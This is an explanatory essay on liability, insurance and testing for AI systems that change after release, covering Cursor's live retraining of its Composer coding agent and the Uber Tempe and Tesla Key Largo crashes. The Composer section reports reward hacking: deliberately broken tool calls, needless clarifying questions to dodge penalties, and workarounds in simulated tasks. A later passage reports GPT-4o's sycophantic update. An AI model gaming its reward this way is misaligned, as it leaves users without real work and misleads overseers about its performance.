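# Liability, insurance and ethical standards for AI systems that keep learning after release

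## How AI systems change after release, and what liability and insurance take for granted

An AI system is a computer program that works out from its input what to predict, write, decide or do, using patterns it learned in training instead of rules written by a programmer. The developer is the company that builds and trains the system, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps without a human choosing each step, and an individual who runs one is called its operator. When an AI system injures someone or loses their money, liability law determines whether anyone must compensate the victim, and insurance spreads the cost over many people who face the same risk. Liability law and insurance both developed around products that do not change after sale.

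Many AI systems change after release. Learning after deployment means any change in a released system's behavior that comes from its use, its stored memory or later retraining. A locked system's model stays fixed until its maker releases a new version, though even a locked system can become more dangerous over time.

### Four ways a released system changes

Retraining is the most thorough change. It replaces the weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model at the core of a modern AI system, and can change behaviour in unintended ways. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the best-known side effect, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones, and gives it as the reason current language models are largely static. A retrained model can also lose part of its safety training, by accident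 or because a malicious user fed it poisoned data. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a model's benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights, so a model that learns in service loses its certification. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, therefore recommends updating a model offline, testing the new version on old and new tasks, and releasing it only once it passes. The developer knows when it has retrained a model and can restore the earlier version if it kept one, but deployers and victims see only the outputs.

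An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, because it keeps notes. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to government guidance, from New South Wales among others, that describes agents as continuously learning. It correctly points out that standard agents run on a frozen model, and that their "memory" is stored text that the software pastes into the model's input at the start of a run or looks up when needed. But this distinction matters less to someone the agent has harmed, since an agent that has stored a mistaken note about which payments its operator approves will later behave differently even though its model is frozen. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts such stores outside the model among the places where learning now happens. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds a second loop, in which feedback changes the agent's policy for choosing what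 to remember. Agents can also change by editing their own standing instructions.

*RADE* (2026) notes that the great advantage of memory is that an item can be corrected or deleted without retraining anything. Whoever holds the memory store, usually the deployer or operator, can make these changes, while the developer of the underlying model may never see the store. Deleting an item does not reverse a payment the agent has already made, and a person has to find the bad item first.

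A third change happens at the supplier. Many deployers use a model over the internet without holding a copy, so the supplier can replace it under the same name. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes a hospital whose diagnostic tool rests on one company's general-purpose model, adapted by another company. The hospital could stop using the tool at any time, but it may have had little control over the design. If the first company replaces its model, it knows when and how the model changed, but the hospital has to find out from a notice, its own tests or a patient's complaint. Only the supplier can restore the old model. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability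 on to deployers, who are often not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. That criticism applies fairly clearly to a replaced model, because the deployer may be liable for a change it did not make and cannot undo.

Finally, a system's performance can change because its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. John Villasenor, in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, imagines a system that reads MRI scans well above a certain image resolution and unreliably below it. If a clinic that bought the system starts to receive low-resolution scans from an older machine elsewhere, the error rate rises although the model's weights haven't changed. Strictly speaking, this is not learning. The deployer is best placed to notice, provided it compares the system's readings with patients' eventual diagnoses. The developer won't know unless somebody sends it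 the results. Nobody can reverse the change in the ordinary sense, but the clinic can restrict the system to high-resolution scans, or the developer can build a version that handles low-resolution ones.

### What a victim has to prove

Liability rules differ between countries, but the main doctrines recur. A recent legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, explains how they apply there. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, barristers and academics, published it in July 2026. It does not bind the courts. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that existing law can largely deal with AI harms. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence will be the main route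 for people who have no contract to rely on, such as a passer-by whom a delivery robot knocks over.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but this gives makers of unpredictable machines limited protection. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, stresses that only the category of harm need be foreseeable, not the precise event. The Law Commission makes the same point with a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant for unknown reasons. A robot moving about a home could foreseeably hurt a child, even if this is unlikely. The family's main difficulty would be proving breach, because the makers owe nothing if they took all reasonable precautions. A&O Shearman's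 *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that an application developer that has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. The law firm finds this somewhat surprising, because it seems to penalise helpfulness, but expects developers' fear of being sued for a missing update to outweigh the temptation not to issue any.

How much care is reasonable? One well-known American answer is a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), named after the judge, Learned Hand, which Herbosch applies to AI. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

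B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital uses an AI system to clear healthy scans. It could pay a radiologist $40,000 a year to reread the cleared scans, which would catch every serious miss. A miss costs $200,000, and tests before purchase put the chance of one at 10% a year. P × L is then $20,000, half the cost of the radiologist, so the hospital can reasonably go without the second reading. If the system later drifts through any of the four changes and the chance rises to 30%, P × L becomes $60,000, and the same omission is negligent. The omission becomes negligent when the chance exceeds B divided by L, which here is 20%.

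The hospital cannot tell when it crosses that line unless somebody is measuring errors. Monitoring is therefore a precaution too, and the same arithmetic applies to it. If monitoring reveals the drift at once, the hospital spends $40,000 on the radiologist and avoids $60,000 of expected harm, a gain of $20,000. The expected gain from monitoring is that $20,000 multiplied by the chance that the drift happens in a given year, so a programme that costs $5,000 is worth having if that chance exceeds 25%. For a locked system in a stable clinic, the chance may well be lower, and a hospital that does not monitor may be acting reasonably. That would be hard to argue for a system whose supplier changes it every month. Drift therefore leaves the formula intact but makes the figure for P unreliable, and the dispute in court shifts from whether the hospital should have hired the radiologist to whether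 it should have known that it needed one.

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless, avoids that dispute. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim for injury and some property damage caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But courts assess the defect as of the day the product was supplied, and the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) acknowledge that victims may have no claim for defects that emerge later. In America, according to Herbosch, a claimant must show, among other things, that the product was unaltered when it did the damage. Villasenor argues that if a scan reader evolves to get better at some abnormalities and much worse at others, the victim can argue that the designers should have built it to evolve differently, which makes the flaw a design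 defect present from the start. On this argument, companies advertise future learning and charge for it, so they should be liable when it turns out badly. This seems convincing for learning that the maker designed into the product, but less so for a note that the customer's own agent wrote to itself.

The British Act mostly covers AI only when it is inside a physical object, so it applies to a household robot but not a chatbot. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until January 2027, proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, a change large enough that the law treats the result as a new product. The European Union has already rewritten its product liability directive.

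Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone acting on one's behalf, such as an employee. The wrongdoer has to be a person. SCL reports the taskforce's view that AI has no legal personality, so nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself, such as an agent that handles a company's correspondence, although an employer remains liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe, remain the organisation's responsibility even when someone else does the work. A&O Shearman gives the taskforce's example of a health service trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

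Whichever doctrine applies, the claimant must prove causation, normally by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct or the product's defect. A defendant may reply that something unconnected intervened, and the Law Commission thinks some will try to argue this about the AI's own unpredicted output. If the system has changed, the claimant must first establish which weights, notes and supplier's model it was using at the moment of harm. Herbosch therefore treats accurate logs as especially important for agents that continue learning or receive updates. Where logs are missing, courts can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce also points to *Fairchild*, a 2002 case in which science could not show which exposure to asbestos had caused a cancer, and the court accepted proof that the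 defendant had materially increased the risk. No court has yet extended that exception beyond personal injury. Herbosch is not very worried about these problems, since medical negligence cases have long dealt with uncertain causes, but those cases can usually draw on the patient's notes, and an overwritten model may no longer exist to be examined.

### How insurance spreads the cost

Insurance replaces a small chance of a ruinous loss with a certain, affordable payment, the premium. If a thousand clinics each have a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of a $200,000 claim, an insurer that covers them all should expect ten claims a year, or $2 million. If the claims are independent, there will be between four and sixteen in about 19 years out of 20. The insurer can charge each clinic $2,000 for the expected loss and perhaps $500 for its own costs and profit. It bases the $2,000 on past experience.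 If the clinics' systems drift until the chance of a claim is three in a hundred, the insurer collects $2,500 per clinic against an expected loss of $6,000, and it may not find out until the claims arrive.

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers limit it by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, or by making cover conditional on certain precautions. When a system changes after release, moral hazard can lead the policyholder to skip monitoring. A fully insured hospital, for example, saves $5,000 a year by not running the monitoring programme that would have detected the drift.

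Correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause, are a bigger problem for this calculation. If all thousand clinics use the same model and the one-in-a-hundred event is a faulty update from its supplier, each clinic's chance of a loss and the long-run average stay the same. But the insurer can now expect no claims in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and a thousand claims in the other, totaling $200 million against annual premiums of $2.5 million. Adding more clinics that use the same model only makes the losses in the bad year larger.

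Insurance also depends on reasonably clear law, because insurers have to estimate what courts will make their customers pay. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make cover harder to get, which can stop projects from starting and leave injured people without help.

### Three assumptions

These doctrines and prices assume that a person could have stepped in. Lawyers and engineers use the term human oversight for an arrangement in which a person is expected to notice an AI system's errors and correct or stop it. The taskforce considers a professional who exercises no oversight of an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's suggestion that courts may also reduce the damages of a user who failed to intervene when errors first emerged. Both rules are sensible if the user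 could see the error and had time to act, but that is less clear when an agent takes a hundred steps while its operator is away.

Product liability, safety certificates and premiums based on last year's claims also assume that the system that caused the harm is the one that was tested. This assumption fails openly when a system is retrained, and without the deployer's knowledge when a supplier replaces it unannounced. An agent's memory changes what the agent does while leaving the tested model in place. When the world changes, the system is still the one that was tested, but the test no longer describes the conditions it works in.

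Liability law also assumes that a claimant can trace the harm back to someone's act. Opinion is divided on how often claimants will be unable to do so. The Law Gazette reported that the taskforce is confident in the common law but expects that "liability gaps" may emerge over proof of causation when autonomous systems make the decisions. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* describes the underlying fear that harm from self-modifying and unintelligible machines will not be traceable to any human wrong. Philosophers call the moral counterpart a responsibility gap. The Law Commission is less worried, because plenty of harm between humans also leaves nobody liable. In its view, the question for each gap is whether the purposes of liability law require filling it.

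## A coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has retrained the editor's built-in AI models on data from its own customers unusually often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company did this with Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands at a programmer's request. Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours, whereas most developers release a new model every few months.

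SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at the end of November that the product had become Grok Build. The model menu on Cursor's home page now lists Grok and no longer lists Composer. The March account therefore describes how the company worked that spring and may not describe how Grok Build works today.

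### How the loop works

The method is reinforcement learning, which gives a model's actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually train coding models this way in simulated workspaces. Jackson and colleagues took their rewards from real users because, they say, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

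Each cycle starts with the version then in service. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from these interactions. It converts the responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and runs the new version through its test suites. If the tests show no significant regressions, it releases the new version and starts again. Speed matters because a reward is most informative about the version that earned it. Data from older versions would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

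Cursor had already used this method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

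0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Below that, the model scores better by showing nothing. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time and compare the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much difference a programmer would feel.

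### Two habits the reward produced

Reward hacking means that a model raises its score in a way its trainers did not intend. Cursor describes two examples from live training.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Some of these calls were invalid, and Cursor at first discarded those examples from the training data, so a broken call could never lower the model's score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful task scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. A genuine attempt with a chance p of success then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative for any task the model fails more than half the time. A broken call scores 0. Training therefore favoured broken calls on hard tasks, and Composer began to produce them there. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the invented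 figures, they would then score −1, which is less than the average for any attempt with some chance of success.

The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wanted some questions, because programmers' requests are often vague. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that in the company's own benchmark, the median request is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines. But however many questions Composer asked, another one never scored worse than editing, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor spotted the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. A reward of zero for doing nothing had been useful in Tab, where making no suggestion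 is often best, but it works badly for an agent whose user has asked for an edit.

Both habits came from scoring rules that people at Cursor had chosen and could later explain briefly. If such a habit caused a loss, someone suing for negligence could point to the rule that discarded the failures and ask whether a careful developer would have checked what behavior it encouraged.

### Whether users expose the faults

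Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, but argue that the hacks are more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for faults that annoy users, such as a tool call that visibly fails.

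Cursor's experience supports the argument only in part. Monitoring caught the needless questions, and a user who gets a polite question has little reason to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a later version, reports that monitoring tools also caught two workarounds in simulated tasks, where there were no users to complain. The model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface.

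The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but Cursor's measures mostly capture what users do within about an hour. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other customers' records. The programmer tries the page, sees that it works, keeps the code and sends no dissatisfied message. Both measures count the edit as a success, and the next update may make similar code slightly more likely. The flaw puts the programmer's customers at risk, and they give Cursor no feedback. Tests before release could catch it, but those described in Cursor's technical report deal largely with things a programmer would notice anyway: how the model handles vague requests, instructions and interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. The test of code quality is the most likely to help. Cursor expects agents to take on longer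 tasks, after which users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should improve the feedback, although users could still miss a hidden flaw.

Some users also want the system to misbehave. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours after it posted racist and sexist messages. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website had promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay is a weaker example of the dangers of learning from the public than it looks, because Neowin reported that some of the shocking posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Users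 had caused the fault, but they also exposed it quickly because the posts were public and obviously offensive. By contrast, someone trying to teach Composer to write insecure code would want the results to look normal. A small group would probably have little effect among billions of tokens, though a large coordinated one might have more.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a closer comparison. The new version, rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new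 model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users exposed this fault within days, which partly supports Cursor. But users had also approved it in the A/B test, the kind of test Cursor relied on. And the person at greatest risk may be the least likely to object. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. A person who really had the disorder might well have pressed thumbs-up.

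OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give more weight to experts who spend time talking to each new model. A company that had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year could do that, but it is hardly practical for one that releases a version every five hours.

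### How much testing each version needs

A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour cycle allows up to 1,752 versions. To see how much testing each would need, start with a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who reported no complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. The reasoning is short. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

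(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. A full year of versions would need about 53 million.

The computing may be affordable. Cursor's list price for Composer 2.5 was $0.50 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million of output. If a trial used 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, which is only a guess, it would cost 7.5 cents. Testing one version would then cost $2,250, and testing a year's worth just under $4 million. Judging whether each of the 30,000 trials was clean is harder, since an automatic checker finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. Good versions could also fail the test. A version that fails once in 30,000 trials on average is three times better than required, yet about 63% of such tests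 would find at least one failure. The developer would then have to run more trials or throw away a good version.

Live use provides trials without separate testing. Tab received 400 million requests a day, or 30,000 every six or seven seconds. But a request counts as a clean trial only if someone can tell that it did not fail, and nobody could tell with the login page. At that volume, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 40,000 failures a day.

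The 3/n rule also assumes that the system stays the same. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, says the trials must be independent and the probability constant. Retraining can change the probability, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials returns to zero with each version. That is probably too strict, because each version is a small adjustment of the last, and the tests and corrected reward rules carry over. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that estimates of the chance of something that has not yet happened should use all the available information, including what was known before the trials.

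One simple way to do this is to count old trials at a discount. Suppose trials keep a fraction a of their value each time the developer releases a new version, and the developer runs k new trials per version. The evidence then builds up towards

k + ak + a²k + … = k / (1 − a).

If a is 0.9, then 3,000 new trials per version are eventually worth 30,000. If a is 0.5, the developer needs 15,000.

The 0.9 is hard to justify. Cursor's technical report offers some support, since the weight changes at each step of Composer 2's training were small enough to compress to a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion weights. But small changes in weights can produce large changes in behaviour, and OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Steady drift is a particular problem because, with a at 0.9, the average trial in the total is nine versions old, or nearly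 two days. If a bad habit grows a little with every release, as the needless questions seem to have done, the old trials make the current version look better than it is.

Medical device regulators deal with this through change control plans, which set the permitted changes and their tests in advance. Insurers have a similar problem when they use old claims to price a changing risk. A customer who wanted to test Composer independently would be worse off than either, because Cursor could replace the version being tested before the customer had finished.

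### Finding the version that did the harm

Suppose thieves exploit the faulty login page seven months after Composer wrote it. At one version every five hours, Cursor would have released about 1,000 newer ones by then. Programmers' usual records show when a line of code changed and under whose account, but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, not whether a human or an AI system changed it.

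The draft standard that Thoughtworks was reviewing, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), is meant to fix this by recording which model and which conversation produced each piece of code. Morph's *Agent Trace*, a software vendor's guide to the format, describes the model field as optional and gives a Claude model's name with its release date as an example. That is enough to identify a model whose weights stay fixed under that name. But Composer's name could cover four or five versions in a day, and at least two are in service at once during an A/B test. Cursor also deployed these versions behind Auto, a setting that chooses the model for the user, so the programmer may not have known that Composer wrote the code.

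A useful record would therefore need an identifier for the exact weights, the time, the user's A/B test group, the standing instructions and tools the model had, and the conversation. If an agent works for several hours, Cursor may release a new version partway through, so the record would need the weights identifier for every step. This doesn't look technically difficult, since Agent Trace lets vendors add their own data, and Cursor already tagged some of Composer 2's training data with the model version that produced it so that it could resume training after an interruption.

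The identifier helps only if the weights still exist. If each release differed from the last by five gigabytes, a rough guess based on Cursor's figure for a training step, a year of changes would take up about nine terabytes. That would fit on one large hard drive, alongside a full copy of the starting model. An expert could then give the original request to the version in question and to the one before it. Because a model's output varies by chance, a single run of each would prove little. But if the later version produced the security flaw in 40 runs out of 1,000 and the earlier one in two out of 1,000, that would be good evidence that the update had made the flaw more likely.

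The programmer can keep the code and the conversation, but only the developer can keep the weights, and storing them costs little. If the weights are missing, it therefore seems especially fair for a court to draw inferences against the developer.

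## The driver who was meant to take over: the Tempe and Key Largo crashes

Many driving systems depend on a person to catch their mistakes. In the crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the driver was looking at or reaching for a phone, and each crash killed a bystander. Neither car was learning on the road, so the crashes show that human oversight can fail even with a locked system.

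### Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Associated Press' *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019) called it the first death in the country involving a self-driving vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The safety driver, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

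| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stand still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
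| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The changing labels caused much of the failure. Each time the software relabelled an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to do so.

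Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. If the hardest permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software would only slow gently. Would braking at once have saved Herzberg? A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. The car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. It therefore needed about 27 metres and had about 22. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so by a rough calculation the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. The delay made things worse, but the software had already wasted more than four seconds by mispredicting her path.

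Uber had also removed two safeguards. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors. The other safeguard was a second crew member in each test car. Uber cut the crew to one person in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars.

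The safety driver's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

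Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber or any of its managers or engineers. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case over from Maricopa County, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury examined the company's decisions.

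### Key Largo

A civil jury did weigh Tesla's responsibility for the Key Largo crash. George McGee owned a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road throughout. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where she decided which claims could go to trial.

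On April 25, 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road near his home, where the system limited its speed to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. About a minute later he dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

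In three months, the Key Largo driver had received 23 "strikeouts", which cut off Autopilot after he repeatedly ignored the car's warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

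The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design had encouraged such behaviour. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs' experts also criticised Autopilot's weak driver monitoring and argued that the system should have warned McGee or braked. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

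This case had weaknesses. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, and that McGee might have been distracted even without it. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars that had no Autopilot. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, though he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom still let the design claim go to trial because, under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes as long as each is substantial.

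In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reported. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), the jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him.

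Missing records were an issue here too. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them.

Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. If the court upholds liability, they want it to strike out the punitive damages or at least limit them to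 three times the "net" compensation. The word "net" matters because three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the award, while three times Tesla's own share is only about $128 million.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Business groups object more broadly in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In August 2026 the Chamber still listed the appeal as pending.

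### Who absorbed the blame

Vasquez is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure over which that person had limited control. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

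The idea fits Tempe fairly well. Uber chose the software's limits, switched off the Volvo braking, removed the second employee and rarely looked at the footage from its in-car cameras, but only Vasquez was convicted. She had some control, though. Her whole job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Elish's argument explains why punishing only her was unfair, but it does not show that she was blameless.

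In Key Largo the idea describes Tesla's defence better than it describes the verdict. Tesla blamed only McGee, and the jury assigned him most of the blame but still made the company pay. The difference from Tempe may owe a lot to the type of proceedings, since a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages. It may also have mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never chosen to use Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking.

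The drivers also had different legal relationships with the companies. Vasquez was an employee, so a civil court could have held Uber vicariously liable for her carelessness without examining the software. The plaintiffs in McGee's case had to prove that something was wrong with the product, because he was a customer. Britain has gone further by passing a law that will relieve the person in a self-driving car of blame for how it drives.

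### A job that people do badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, since even a motivated person struggles to concentrate for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an understanding of the situation that takes time to build up. Failures also tend to come in unusual conditions, so the person needs more skill than an ordinary operator but gets less practice. Someone who approves a software agent's actions has much the same job.

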